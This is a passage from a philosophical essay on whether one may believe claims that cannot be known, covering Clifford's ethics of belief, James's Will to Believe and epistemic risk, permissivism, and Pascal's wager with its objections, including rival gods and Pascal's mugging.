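Williamson thinks that full belief cannot be separated from assertion in this way. Suppose a woman says "I don't know Peter will come, but I fully believe it", and fully believes what she says. She then fully believes both that Peter will come and that she does not know he will. If she is rational, she should be able to combine these beliefs and think "Peter will come, but I don't know that he will", which is Moore's absurd sentence again. This argument assumes that a rational person who believes two things separately will also believe them together. Rosenkranz denies that justification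 for two separate beliefs always carries over to their combination, though his stronger principle also rules out this particular pair.

The separation also raises a problem about action. John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley argue that people should treat a claim as a reason for acting only if they know it. If they are right, the agnostic theist could believe that God exists but should not treat God's existence as a reason to pray. Her reason would have to be that God may exist, which someone without the belief could also act on.

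### The galaxy and God

The vanished galaxy causes little trouble for either side. If an astronomer can know from well-tested laws that the sun will still exist tomorrow, she can perhaps know in the same way that the galaxy still exists, in which case the knowledge norm allows her to believe it. If knowledge requires a possible check, the claim is unknowable, but the evidence for it is just as strong. It would then be more sensible to give up the norm than to stop believing that the galaxy still exists.

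A more specific claim about the galaxy can resemble the claim that your lottery ticket lost. Suppose astronomers calculated that one in a million such galaxies has by now merged with a neighbour. They should then be extremely confident that this one has not merged, but whether they should believe it is as disputed as in the lottery case.

An all-powerful God could make himself known, so the agnostic theist is safer saying only that she does not know that God exists, not that nobody could know it. If she also thinks there is good evidence for God, such as the order of the universe, her position is like the historian's. She may believe if and only if evidence short of knowledge can justify belief.

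Her position is much weaker if she thinks that no evidence bears on the question at all. The historian's example does not help her, and even the weak sense of "believe" requires her to find the claim likely. Avnur defends her by arguing that believing without any evidence either way is not irrational, just as wiggling your toes for no reason is not irrational, because there is no reason against it. This defence does not cover the case of Caesar's hairs, since there the evidence supports a credence of 0.5 and so counts against being confident of either answer.

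The permission to believe is very broad in God's case. It covers belief in a malicious creator as well as a good one, although nobody can consistently believe that a single creator is both. An agnostic theist who believes in a good creator must therefore have chosen that belief for reasons other than evidence, and Clifford and James disagreed about whether that is ever permissible.

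## Is it wrong to believe when the evidence cannot decide?

Clifford thought that believing without enough evidence was a moral wrong, not just a mistake. According to Bivona's *On W. K. Clifford and 'The Ethics of Belief,' 11 April 1876*, he first argued this before the Metaphysical Society, which Huxley had joined. Clifford's *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) opens with a shipowner about to send an old ship to sea full of emigrants. He knows that she was not well built and has often needed repairs, and he wonders whether to pay for an overhaul. But he tells himself that she has survived many storms and that Providence will protect the families on board. By the time she sails, he sincerely believes she is safe. She sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance money.

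Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of the deaths because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had. He would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, since what matters is how he came by the belief, not whether it was true. One could object that the owner was wrong only to let the ship sail, and that he could have had it inspected however sure he felt. Clifford agrees that he should have, but adds that someone who believes one side of a question, or even wants to, cannot investigate it as fairly as someone in doubt.

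Most beliefs do not put lives at risk, so Clifford needs further reasons to extend this verdict to all of them. He thinks that no belief is private, because people inherit their ideas and hand them on, and even a villager talking in an alehouse can help to keep a superstition alive. He also thinks that careless believing is a habit. Just as a thief makes himself dishonest even if he does his victim little harm, a person who believes on too little evidence makes herself credulous even if the belief happens to be true. He adds that credulity damages trust, since people take less care to tell the truth to someone who does not care whether her beliefs are true. Clifford concludes that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence".

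These are good reasons for caution, but they do not show that believing without sufficient evidence is always wrong. Someone who believes on a hunch that Caesar had an even number of hairs harms nobody. Clifford offers no evidence on the psychological question of whether the hunch will make her careless about ships. Scott Aikin and Robert Talisse, who side with Clifford, compare such a person to a dieter who gives in "just this once". Magnus (2020) answers in *William James on risk, efficacy, and evidentialism* that he has sometimes eaten a whole packet of sweets after meaning to eat two, but that this is no reason never to open a packet.

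An evidentialist can drop the claim that believing without sufficient evidence is morally wrong and still hold that it is unreasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010) separates two steps in Clifford's reasoning. One is that we have an epistemic duty to have sufficient evidence for our beliefs, and the other is that we have a moral duty to fulfil our epistemic duties. Even if the moral step fails, the hunch about Caesar can still be unreasonable.

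Clifford's principle also depends on what counts as sufficient evidence. In *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything*, Van Inwagen reports that some philosophers have objected that if every belief needs evidence, we soon reach questions nobody can answer, such as what evidence shows that our senses are reliable. *The Will to Believe*, a set of Princeton University course notes, raises the question of whether there is sufficient evidence for the principle itself. David Hume's rule that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence" needs no cut-off. The University of Colorado's *Philosophy 1600* notes that once belief comes in degrees, we can do without the idea of sufficient evidence. On Hume's rule, a person whose evidence is evenly balanced should keep a credence of about 0.5.

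Clifford applies his principle to claims that nobody can check. Suppose a visitor who seems to come from heaven tells you many things that you later find to be true. This gives you good reason to trust him about other things you could check, but not about matters no human could check, because you have no grounds for thinking he knows about those. Clifford still says that we often have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence does not justify belief, partly because acting may produce better evidence.

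### James's thesis

James replied in *The Will to Believe*, a lecture to the philosophy clubs of Yale and Brown that he published in 1896. He calls a choice between two hypotheses an option and distinguishes options in several ways.

An option is live if both hypotheses have some appeal for the person choosing, so the same option can be live for one person and dead for another. James thought that the choice between theosophy, an occult movement of the time, and Islam would be dead for his audience, but that the choice between agnosticism and Christianity would be live.

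An option is forced if you cannot avoid choosing. If James tells you to call his theory either true or false, the option is not forced, because you can decline to judge the theory. If he tells you to accept a truth or go without it, the option is forced, because declining to choose means going without it.

An option is momentous if the opportunity is unique, the stakes are high and the decision is irreversible. James's example is an invitation to join Fridtjof Nansen's expedition to the North Pole. By contrast, a chemist who spends a year testing a hypothesis loses only that time if the work is unsuccessful.

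James calls an option genuine if it is live, forced and momentous. He holds that when a genuine option cannot by its nature be decided on intellectual grounds, our passional nature may, and must, decide it. Jackman (1999), in *Prudential Arguments, Naturalized Epistemology, and the Will to Believe*, stresses that "passional nature" includes hopes, fears, prejudices and the effects of upbringing as well as desires. By "must", James means that once the evidence has run out, only something other than evidence can decide. He does not mean that people have a duty to believe, since he says they may wait if they like. But leaving the question open is also a passional decision, and it carries the same risk of losing the truth.

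James's thesis covers few of the claims that nobody can know. Whether Caesar had an even number of hairs is neither live nor momentous for anyone. The evidence favours the claim that the vanished galaxy still exists, so we don't need passion to decide. Set theorists can wait for a better axiom before they judge the continuum hypothesis, and James advises waiting wherever nothing forces a choice. The case he cares about is the existence of God. He would agree with Clifford about the shipowner, who could have settled the question by having the ship inspected.

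### Gaining truth and avoiding error

James observes that "believe truth" and "shun error" are different commands. As Horowitz explains in *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"*, a person could be sure of believing every truth by believing everything, and of avoiding every error by believing nothing. Everyone else has to balance the two goals. James thinks Clifford puts avoiding error first because he is afraid of being duped, and compares Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever to avoid a single wound. Evidence about the world cannot show how bad it is to be wrong compared with how good it is to be right.

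Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, gives this argument a mathematical form that he takes from the work of Thomas Kelly, Kenny Easwaran and Kevin Dorst. A true belief scores +R, a false belief scores −W, and neutrality scores 0. If the evidence makes a claim probable to degree r, the expected score of believing it is

rR − (1 − r)W

This is above 0, and so better than neutrality, if

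r > W / (R + W)

In *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality*, Schwarz considers a claim with a probability of 0.8. If the value of being right (R) and the penalty for being wrong (W) are both 1, the threshold for belief is 0.5 and the expected score for believing is 0.6, so a person should believe the claim. If she minds being wrong ten times as much as she likes being right, W is 10. The threshold rises to 10/11, or about 0.91, and the expected score falls to −1.2, so she should stay neutral. James and Clifford could agree about all the evidence and still reach different conclusions because they weigh being right and being wrong differently.

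The formula gives an awkward result when the evidence is evenly balanced, which is the case James needs. At a probability of 0.5, believing the claim and believing its denial have the same expected score, (R − W)/2. If R is 2 and W is 1, each scores 0.5 and neutrality scores 0, so someone with these weights should take a side, but the formula doesn't determine which. Pettigrew lists neutrality as permissible here too, but by his own scores it ties with the others only if R and W are equal. He also points out that if they are equal, it is permissible to believe a claim and its denial at the same time, which seems wrong. When R is greater than W, believing both is guaranteed a positive score.

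The formula also omits James's condition that the option must be momentous. A person who values truth more than she fears error would have to take a side on Caesar's hairs, and could do so by tossing a coin. So the argument shows that Clifford's caution is not compulsory, but it supports belief in God no more than atheism.

One way to decide is to give different truths different values. On the Princeton University notes' interpretation, James holds that being right that God exists is immensely valuable, and being right that God does not exist is worth much less. Suppose a true belief in God scores 10, a true disbelief scores 1, and either kind of error scores −1. Then belief has the better expected score even if the probability of God is only 0.2, since 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 is 1.2, while disbelief scores 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1, or 0.6. If the reward for true belief is large enough, belief has the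 better expected score at almost any probability, much as in Pascal's argument. An atheist who thinks it equally valuable to be free of an illusion would choose other numbers.

Schwarz asks what these numbers measure, since they are not supposed to represent practical desires. He can make sense of them only by inferring them from how much support a person needs before she believes something. He adds that if belief requires only a probability above some threshold, familiar problems follow, such as having to believe of every lottery ticket that it will lose.

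Magnus thinks scientists often rely on James's argument, even though James told them to wait. In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid. Barry Marshall believed that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, caused them, although the evidence was ambiguous and experiments on piglets had shown no effect. He swallowed a vial of the bacteria and fell ill, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for this research. Magnus points out that Marshall had already recommended treating ulcer patients on the basis of his hypothesis, which suggests that he believed it and was not only betting on a promising idea.

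Marshall's belief had no effect on whether bacteria cause ulcers, so the argument about truth and error applies to facts that do not depend on us. His experiment could have shown him that he was wrong, but nothing will correct a mistaken belief about an unknowable claim, so the error may last for life. On the other hand, Marshall's colleagues could expect to learn the answer by waiting, while a person who waits for evidence about an unknowable claim will get none.

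### Can the same evidence justify different beliefs?

If James is right about the weights, two people with the same evidence can reasonably differ, a view called permissivism. The opposing view, the uniqueness thesis, is that a body of evidence always singles out one rational attitude towards a claim, whoever has the evidence. Kelly states the thesis this way in his *Online Papers* but rejects it. Roger White has argued for it.

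Kelly's argument, as Pettigrew reconstructs it, works even if everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose you are about to draw a ball at random from an urn with seven purple balls and three green ones, so the probability of purple is 0.7. Someone whose R and W are both 1 has a threshold of 0.5 and should believe that the ball will be purple. Someone whose R is 1 and W is 3 has a threshold of 0.75 and should suspend judgment.

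A defender of uniqueness can reply that both people have drawn the same conclusion from the evidence, since both have a credence of 0.7. Kelly's argument does not extend to credences, as Pettigrew acknowledges, following Horowitz. Suppose we measure the inaccuracy of a credence by the square of its distance from the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. For the purple ball, a credence of 0.7 has an expected inaccuracy of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², which is 0.21. Every other credence has a higher expected inaccuracy. For a credence of 0.9, it is 0.25. So an evidentialist who thinks in credences, as Hume's rule suggests, can accept what James says about belief and still insist that the evidence fixes how confident a person should be.

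A single exception would refute uniqueness. *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* mentions Miriam Schoenfield's suggestion that belief in God is an exception, at least on some bodies of evidence. But a disagreement about God between two reasonable people is an exception only if they have the same evidence. If evidence includes religious experiences, or whatever each person reasonably takes for granted, two people hardly ever have the same evidence, so a defender of uniqueness can accept that both are reasonable.

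Permissivists have to explain why a person may not switch between permitted opinions whenever she likes. Pettigrew holds that a change of credence counts as learning and so must follow Bayes' rule, which forbids changes without new evidence. According to Babic's (2025) review of *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, Pettigrew adds that a person may stop trusting her old credences and start again, and that doing so is neither rational nor irrational. Babic finds it hard to tell a fresh start from an update that breaks Bayes' rule.

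### Choosing a starting point without probabilities

The formula for belief needs a probability, and for many unknowable claims there is no agreed one. Pettigrew once defended the principle of indifference for such cases, which divides credence equally among the possibilities, but he no longer accepts his argument for it. His example is his six-year-old godson, who knows only the names of the three candidates in an American presidential election. The result of dividing credence equally depends on how the boy lists the possibilities, as it does with the possible creators of the universe. Pettigrew thinks the boy could rationally start with many different credences, and that which ones are rational depends on the boy's attitude to risk.

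The rule he proposes extends one named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz. A cautious person might judge an option only by its worst possible outcome. Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of the worst and the best. Pettigrew's generalised version ranks all the possible outcomes from best to worst and gives each place in the ranking a weight λ, with the weights adding up to 1. If u₁ is the value of the best outcome, u₂ that of the second best and so on, the option is worth

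λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

When a person uses this rule to choose a credence, the outcomes are degrees of accuracy. Take a single claim, and use the squared distance again. A credence c of 0.5 or more has an inaccuracy of (1 − c)² if the claim is true, which is the better case, and of c² if it is false. Someone who gives the better case a weight of 0.8 wants to minimize

0.8(1 − c)² + 0.2c²

The lowest value is 0.16, at a credence of 0.8. A credence of 0.2 scores the same, because its better case is that the claim is false. This person may start with a credence of 0.8 or 0.2 in God's existence, but not with 0.5, which scores 0.25. Someone who gives the better case a weight of 0.5 or less has to start at 0.5. After that, both people follow Bayes' rule. So James's point does apply to credences, provided that no probability is available at the start.

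Schwarz objects that the rule permits absurd starting credences. Suppose the first 17 birds you see on an island are green. You should expect the next one to be green too. But Bayes' rule supports this only if you started with more credence in green birds following green birds than in a sudden change of colour. The rule for choosing credences gives no reason to start that way, because it treats all possibilities alike. A risk-averse person has to give every sequence of colours the same credence. If there are five possible colours, her credence that the next bird is green will still be 1/5 after 17 green birds. A person who likes risk may start with credences that make her expect green, but she may also start with ones that make her expect blue.

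The same objection applies to the vanished galaxy. The case for its existence depended on starting with more credence in laws that hold everywhere than in laws that stop holding beyond our reach. A risk-taker could start the other way round, and no observation would correct her. According to Babic, Pettigrew answers that rationality permits these unhelpful starting points but does not require them, and that people who start out convinced of a conspiracy theory may be wrong to act on it. But if their belief is rational, the rule has not explained what is wrong with it, and Babic would have liked Pettigrew to say more about this. Schwarz's objection does not affect Kelly's argument, because Kelly assumes that the evidence fixes the probabilities.

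### Beliefs that help make themselves true

In other essays James describes a climber who can escape a mountain only by a dangerous leap. If he is confident, he will probably succeed, and if he doubts himself, he will fall. James gives similar examples in *The Will to Believe*. Whether you like me often depends on whether I first assume that you do and show you trust. A few robbers can loot a whole train because they count on one another, while each passenger expects to be shot if he resists alone. If each passenger believed the others would rise with him, they would all rise. James thinks it absurd to forbid a belief for lack of evidence when the belief would help to create the fact.

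Aikin and Talisse answer that a climber who knows how his confidence affects his chances does have evidence, namely the confidence itself. Magnus replies that the climber has this evidence only after he has chosen a credence. Suppose that his chance of survival exactly equals his credence that he will survive. Then any credence will be accurate, so evidence cannot determine which one he should have. If gusts of wind also cause one jump in ten to fail, his chance is 0.9 times his credence, and the only credence that matches his chance is 0. A climber who cared only about accuracy would then be certain that he was going to die, and that belief would be accurate. It is surely better for him to be certain that he will survive and have a 0.9 chance of surviving.

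This argument works only where belief affects the fact. It can justify trusting a new friend, but not believing that a bat has feelings, because the bat has them or lacks them whatever we think. Likewise, believing in God does not bring him into existence. James takes religion to make two claims, that the best things are eternal and that we are better off even now if we believe this. Believing might make the second claim true, for instance by giving comfort, but it would not make anything eternal.

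### Evidence that reaches only believers

James therefore relies on a different argument for belief in God. Perhaps the evidence for God depends on us, even though God's existence does not. A man who trusts nobody without proof will miss the friendships that a more trusting person would make. Likewise, if the universe has a personal side, someone who waits for proof may never meet it. James concludes that a rule of thinking is irrational if it would keep him from acknowledging certain kinds of truth even if they were there.

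This conclusion is too strong, since any cautious rule will shut out some truths. A rule against believing in Russell's teapot would keep us from acknowledging the teapot if it existed. James needs a reason to think that religious evidence in particular is available only to believers, but that claim is part of the religious hypothesis that he is asking whether to believe. Followers of any religion could make the same claim about their own.

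Clifford's worry about biased inquiry also applies. Believers who report meeting God might be perceiving something that others miss, or they might be interpreting their experiences in light of their existing beliefs. Clifford argues that the peace believers find in a doctrine shows that it is comforting, not that it is true. A person may also be able to meet God half-way without believing. She could pray and keep an open mind, as one can be friendly to a stranger without assuming that he likes her.

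Where the argument succeeds, the claim is not unknowable in the sense used here, because believers could come to know it, and only people who insist on staying neutral would be unable to find out. So the argument does not help with claims such as the one about Caesar's hairs, for which no evidence is available to anyone.

### Does the agnostic have to choose?

Critics object that the religious option is not forced, because a person can believe, disbelieve or do neither. James makes it forced by framing the choice as one between accepting a truth and going without it. But on that test every option is forced, including whether to believe that Caesar had an even number of hairs. James therefore adds that the religious option is forced with respect to religion's benefits. The agnostic avoids error if religion is false, but if it is true she misses its benefits just as the atheist does. He compares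 her to a man who puts off proposing to a woman indefinitely because he is not sure she will turn out to be an angel.

This reply assumes that only believers get the benefits. If God values honest doubt as much as belief, the agnostic loses nothing. It also assumes that she cannot live religiously without believing. Bertrand Russell objected that a walker at a fork in the road can take one path as a working hypothesis without believing it is right. Jackman answers on James's behalf that the walker can turn back, whereas a momentous choice is irrevocable, and that James equates belief with willingness to act irrevocably.

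Acting on a claim does not seem to require believing it, if believing it means taking it to be true. A climber who will certainly freeze if she stays may jump with all her strength while thinking she will probably fall. James could say that anyone willing to act has at least some tendency to believe. But then an agnostic who prays has that tendency too, so she need not choose between neutrality and the religious life.

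### Does James license wishful thinking?

James knew that people would accuse him of letting them believe whatever they liked. He quotes a schoolboy who said that faith is believing what you know is not true, and replies that his thesis covers only live options that the intellect cannot decide. This limit excludes anyone who ignores evidence, as the shipowner did. It does not exclude superstitions that a person happens to find plausible, because upbringing often makes a hypothesis live. James says that earlier wishes and influences have killed most of our dead hypotheses, so being live is no sign that a claim is true.

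A believer's mistake can also harm others. The Princeton University notes observe that James never really considers cases in which other people's welfare depends on what someone believes. Their example is the leader of a revolt who can win only if he is confident of winning, but whose followers will suffer terribly if he loses. Similarly, a farmer who would like to believe that his animals feel nothing might say that the option is live and momentous and that no evidence can decide it. If he is wrong, the animals suffer. James bases his right to believe on the importance of his own stake in the question, which suggests that the right covers only risks that the believer takes for himself. He does not say so, but this limit would answer much of Clifford's complaint, since in Clifford's example the emigrants drowned, not the shipowner.

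James also does not claim that a belief is reasonable because it is useful. Jackman points out that if he did, he would have no reason to restrict his thesis to questions that evidence cannot settle, since a belief can be useful whatever the evidence. The thesis also covers the climber who believes that he will fall, though the belief may kill him. James thinks this climber is foolish but within his rights.

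## Can the expected benefit of a belief justify holding it?

In his unfinished notes on the wager in *Pensées*, Pascal argued that a belief can be worth holding for the benefits it brings. He starts from the premise that nobody can find out whether God exists. If there is a God, we have nothing in common with him, so "Reason can decide nothing here". Pascal compares the question to a coin toss at the far end of an infinite distance. When an imagined opponent replies that the right course is not to bet at all, he answers, "you must wager. It is not optional."

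Pascal argues that we should believe in God, without trying to show that God exists. Because people cannot believe at will, he speaks of wagering for God. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, takes this to mean adopting a way of life that fosters belief and keeping to it until death.

### Two kinds of benefit

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatic Arguments and Belief in God* distinguishes truth-dependent benefits, which a believer receives only if the belief is true, from truth-independent benefits, which she receives either way. Heaven is an example of the first and comfort of the second, since a false belief can also comfort someone. A character in David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* makes a truth-independent argument when he says that even corrupt religion is better than none, because belief in an afterlife supports morality.

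The expected value of a truth-dependent benefit is its value multiplied by the probability that the belief is true. A truth-independent benefit, such as comfort, counts in full however improbable the belief is. But other beliefs may bring the same comfort, in which case it does not favour any one of them.

Pascal's main argument relies on heaven. At the end he adds that a person who wagers for God will become honest, humble and generous, and will "gain in this life". If so, she is better off wagering whether or not God exists, and she does not need to estimate the probability that he does. The argument then depends on whether a religious life is better for the person who lives it.

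### The calculation

To find the expected value of an action, we multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. If a coin toss wins you $10 on heads and costs you $1 on tails, the bet has an expected value of 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50, so it is worth taking. In Pascal's case, p is a person's credence that God exists, and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are finite values.

| | God exists (p) | God does not exist (1 − p) | Expected value |
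|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ | ∞ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ | finite |

If p is above 0, the expected value of wagering for God is

p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₁ = ∞

The expected value of wagering against God is p × f₂ + (1 − p) × f₃, which is finite. Pascal concludes that a rational person will wager for God.

This formula does not include the premise that reason cannot settle the question. The result is the same whether p is 0.5 or one in a trillion, so the calculation would require belief even if the evidence against God were very strong. Pascal uses the premise to argue that if nothing counts for or against God, a person does not offend her reason by choosing either side and may let her happiness decide. The premise, rather than the calculation, therefore limits the argument to open questions, much as James limited his.

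### Can anyone refuse the bet?

A person whose credence in God is 0 can refuse Pascal's wager, because 0 × ∞ counts as 0. She might think that an all-powerful and perfectly good being is a contradiction. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, doubt that anyone is entitled to be so certain. A mathematical conjecture that nobody has proved or refuted is either necessarily true or necessarily false, yet it would be rash to give it a credence of exactly 0 or 1.

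Hájek argues that an agnostic whose confidence is a range starting at 0 can also refuse the wager. At every credence above 0, wagering for God is infinitely better. At 0 she has to compare f₁ with f₃, and if a religious life would leave her worse off, she should wager against God. Because the better choice depends on which credence in her range she uses, rationality does not require her to wager. Duncan replies that this agnostic would refuse to pay a penny for a ticket that pays $100 million if God exists. He adds that even if her range is reasonable, she should treat herself as uncertain which credence in it is right. If she is cautious, she will compare the worst expected value each choice could have. Suppose God punishes unbelievers, and the punishment is 1,000 times as bad as the loss from a mistaken religious life. She may then refuse the wager only if the top of her range is no higher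 than 1 in 1,000.

Someone may also assign no probability at all to God's existence, and then she cannot calculate the expected value of believing. Pascal's premise that reason can decide nothing about God makes this a natural position. We can give heads a probability of 0.5 because we know something about coins, but if Pascal is right, it is unclear how reason could give us a probability that God exists.

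### Tossing a coin for God

The philosopher Antony Duff and, in more detail, Hájek accept all of Pascal's premises but deny that his conclusion follows. Suppose you toss a fair coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. The expected value of this plan is half of infinity plus half of something finite, which is still infinite, so the plan is as good as wagering outright. Wagering only if your lottery ticket wins is just as good. Even if you ignore Pascal and go out for a hamburger, there is some small chance that you will end up wagering for God, and that chance multiplied by infinity is also infinite. Since every action has the same expected value, the calculation gives you no reason to choose belief.

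George Schlesinger proposes breaking the tie by choosing the action most likely to win the infinite reward. Hájek finds this plausible but points out that it adds a premise. Bradley Monton thinks we do not need a tie-breaker. He argues that if the coin lands tails, you are back where you started and have the same reason to toss it again, so you will almost certainly end up wagering for God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* reports a counterexample by Robertson. You roll a four-sided die, then a nine-sided one, then a sixteen-sided one and so on, and wager for God if any of them lands on 1. The chance of rolling a 1 shrinks so fast that even an endless series of rolls gives you only a 1/2 chance of ever wagering for God.

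A better reply is that something must be wrong with the arithmetic. Jackson and Rogers (2019), in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, describe two equally good heavens that last forever. You have a 0.999999 chance of reaching one and a 0.000001 chance of reaching the other. You should clearly prefer the first, though both chances have infinite expected value. Any sensible way of comparing infinite rewards must therefore take probability into account, which makes wagering outright better than tossing a coin to decide whether to wager.

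### What could an infinite reward be?

Standard decision theory does not allow infinite values. Suppose someone prefers heaven to $1 and prefers $1 to nothing. The theory requires that some chance of heaven be worth exactly $1 to her. If heaven has infinite value, there is no such chance, because any chance above zero is worth more than $1 and a zero chance is worth less.

Hájek considers several ways to repair the wager, one of which uses the surreal numbers, a number system with infinite numbers of different sizes. If heaven is worth the infinite number ω, a coin toss for heaven is worth only ω/2, which is less than ω. But ω + 1 is greater than ω, and ω² is infinitely greater. Pascal wrote that adding one to infinity adds nothing to it, and Hájek takes him to mean that nothing could be better than heaven. Hájek thinks any version of the wager faces a dilemma. If adding to heaven's value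 makes no difference, neither does halving the chance of it, so the coin toss is as good as wagering outright. If halving the chance does make a difference, heaven is not the best possible thing.

This is a more serious problem for Pascal's theology than for the wager. Jackson and Rogers accept that heaven could be better, since this is much easier to believe than indifference between a 0.9 and a 0.1 chance of heaven. They assume that a finite being can feel only a finite amount of pleasure at any moment, though it may feel pleasure forever. They compare two rewards by adding up each one over longer and longer periods and finding what the ratio of the totals approaches. An eternity at 100 units of happiness a day is then 100 times as good as an eternity at one unit a day, and a half chance of either is half as good as having it for certain.

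Jackson and Rogers conclude that it is irrational to ignore possible rewards and punishments after death. On this method, finite gains and losses matter only when the infinite ones are balanced. Someone who followed it would have to give up everything she values on earth for the slightest improvement in her chance of heaven. A critic could reasonably see this demand for sacrifice as evidence against the method.

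### A finite wager

The wager also works with finite numbers, but then the verdict depends on them. Let an unbeliever's life have the value 0 whether or not God exists. Let R be the reward for a believer if God exists and c the cost of a religious life if God does not exist. Wagering for God has the expected value

p × R − (1 − p) × c

and is the better choice if p is greater than c / (R + c). With a reward of 1,000 and a cost of 10, the threshold is about 0.0099.

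| Credence p | Reward R | Cost c | Expected value of wagering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 10 | 40.5 | Wager for God |
| 0.005 | 1,000 | 10 | −4.95 | Wager against God |
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 100 | −45 | Wager against God |
| 0.005 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 4,990.05 | Wager for God |

The verdict changes if the person becomes more sceptical, as in the second row, or has to give up more, as in the third. If she gives up nothing, because a religious life is at least as good as any other, she should wager at any credence above 0.

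Rota (2016) defends an argument of this kind in *A Better Version of Pascal's Wager*. He says that committing seriously to living a Christian life is rational for anyone who reasonably has a credence of at least one-half in Christianity. This claim is much weaker than Pascal's and easier to defend, but it gives no guidance to most agnostics.

Hájek describes a finite version that applies to as many people as the original. Only finitely many people will ever live, so there is a smallest credence above 0 that any of them ever has in God. A large enough finite reward would make wagering the better choice even for the person with that credence, as the last row of the table suggests. But we would be choosing the size of the reward to get this result. If we can't use reason to decide whether God exists, we can hardly use it to decide how large his reward would be.

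### Rival gods

The French philosopher Denis Diderot objected that an imam could reason the same way as Pascal. If Christianity and Islam each promise infinite reward, Pascal's original calculation favours both equally. If each also threatens the other's followers with infinite punishment, the expected values become infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

Some defenders answer that choosing a religion is still better than having none. That would be true if only believers could be rewarded, but a god might reward honest doubters and give believers nothing. Hume suggested that if God took offence at human folly, only philosophical sceptics would deserve his indulgence. The reward also need not come from a god. Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober imagine undiscovered laws of nature that give atheists eternal pleasure after death and theists eternal pain.

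A sceptic cannot defeat the wager merely by pointing out that a doubter-rewarding god is possible, as Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager*, argues, because the probabilities of the rival gods matter too. In the finite example, let q be the probability of a god who gives unbelievers the same reward R and believers nothing. Wagering for God is now better only if

(p − q) × R > (1 − p) × c

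If p is 0.05, R is 1,000 and c is 10, q must be below 0.0405. If R is 1,000,000, any q below 0.04999 is low enough. As the reward grows, the cost of a religious life matters less, and the result depends almost entirely on whether p is greater than q.

Duncan thinks defenders of the wager cannot show that God is more likely to reward believers than doubters. A Christian can point to the New Testament, while no scripture describes a god who prefers sceptics. Duncan answers that the Gospels contradict one another in places, and that their authors were not eyewitnesses and wrote decades after the events. Christians will give this testimony more weight than he does, but the dispute is then about evidence. If reason can decide nothing here, it cannot show that God favours believers, so the wager needs some evidence. If the evidence does favour a god who rewards believers, even slightly, a large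 reward can make that a strong reason to wager.

Jackson and Rogers accept that probabilities matter and include rival religions in their calculation. Their fictional character Peter considers eight worldviews, with simplified rewards and punishments. His credence is 0.5 in atheism, 0.2 in the view that everyone reaches heaven and 0.1 or less in each of the others. Atheism has the highest expected value over 100 years. Buddhism, which they give an afterlife of 100 trillion years, has the highest over that period. As the period grows without limit, Islam has the highest, although Peter's credence in it is only 0.03. He has the same credence in Mormonism and Hinduism, and Islam ranks above them only because Jackson and Rogers assign it a hell twice as painful. On this method, a religion can rank higher because its punishment is worse, even if it is no more probable.

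### Inventing payoffs

The same method may not tell us what to believe about every unknowable claim. For example, it makes no difference to believers whether Caesar had an even number of hairs. We can invent a god who gives eternal happiness to those who believe that the number was even, but we can just as easily invent one who gives the same reward for believing that it was odd. If the two gods are equally probable, the expected benefits of the two beliefs cancel out.

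The galaxy is a harder case for the method. Suppose someone invents a god who rewards people for believing that the galaxy stopped existing once it was out of reach. The evidence is strongly against that belief, but if the promised reward is large enough, the expected benefit outweighs the harm of being wrong. Pascal's restriction to questions that reason cannot settle would exclude this bet, but we would have to add it as a separate rule.

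Such inventions are endless, since, as James Cargile points out, for every number there could be a god who would rather contemplate that number than do anything else. Jeff Jordan would dismiss outlandish gods because no tradition supports them. This limit is principled if a tradition is evidence, for instance because it preserves people's reports of experiences. A god invented for the sake of argument has no such support, since the philosopher would have invented him whether or not he existed. Tradition without such evidence is a poorer guide, because a new religion could be true and an old one false. Jordan's limit still leaves serious rivals, because, as Paul Saka notes, even Pascal's first readers knew of many religions, including Islam, Judaism and several kinds of Protestantism.

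William Lycan and Schlesinger appeal to simplicity instead. They argue that an absolutely perfect being is the simplest kind of god, while the description of any other god leaves questions open. Even if they are right, it does not follow that a perfect being would prefer believers to honest doubters.

Invented payoffs also cause problems outside religion. In a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Hájek and Jackson retell, a mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days of life. Pascal thinks the chance of this is one in 10 quadrillion, and the wallet is worth one happy day to him. The expected benefit is 100 happy days, so he hands over the wallet. If he had been more sceptical, the mugger could have promised more.

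Jackson and Rogers suggest that Pascal's credence should fall as the mugger's promise grows. A liar can name a large number as easily as a small one, so a larger promise is a reason for more doubt. But unless credence falls at least as fast as the promise grows, the mugger still gains by promising more. A general preference for simple hypotheses would not make it fall that fast. If each extra binary digit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability, changing 10¹⁸ days to 10⁹⁹ takes only a few extra digits, so the probability falls far less than the promise grows.

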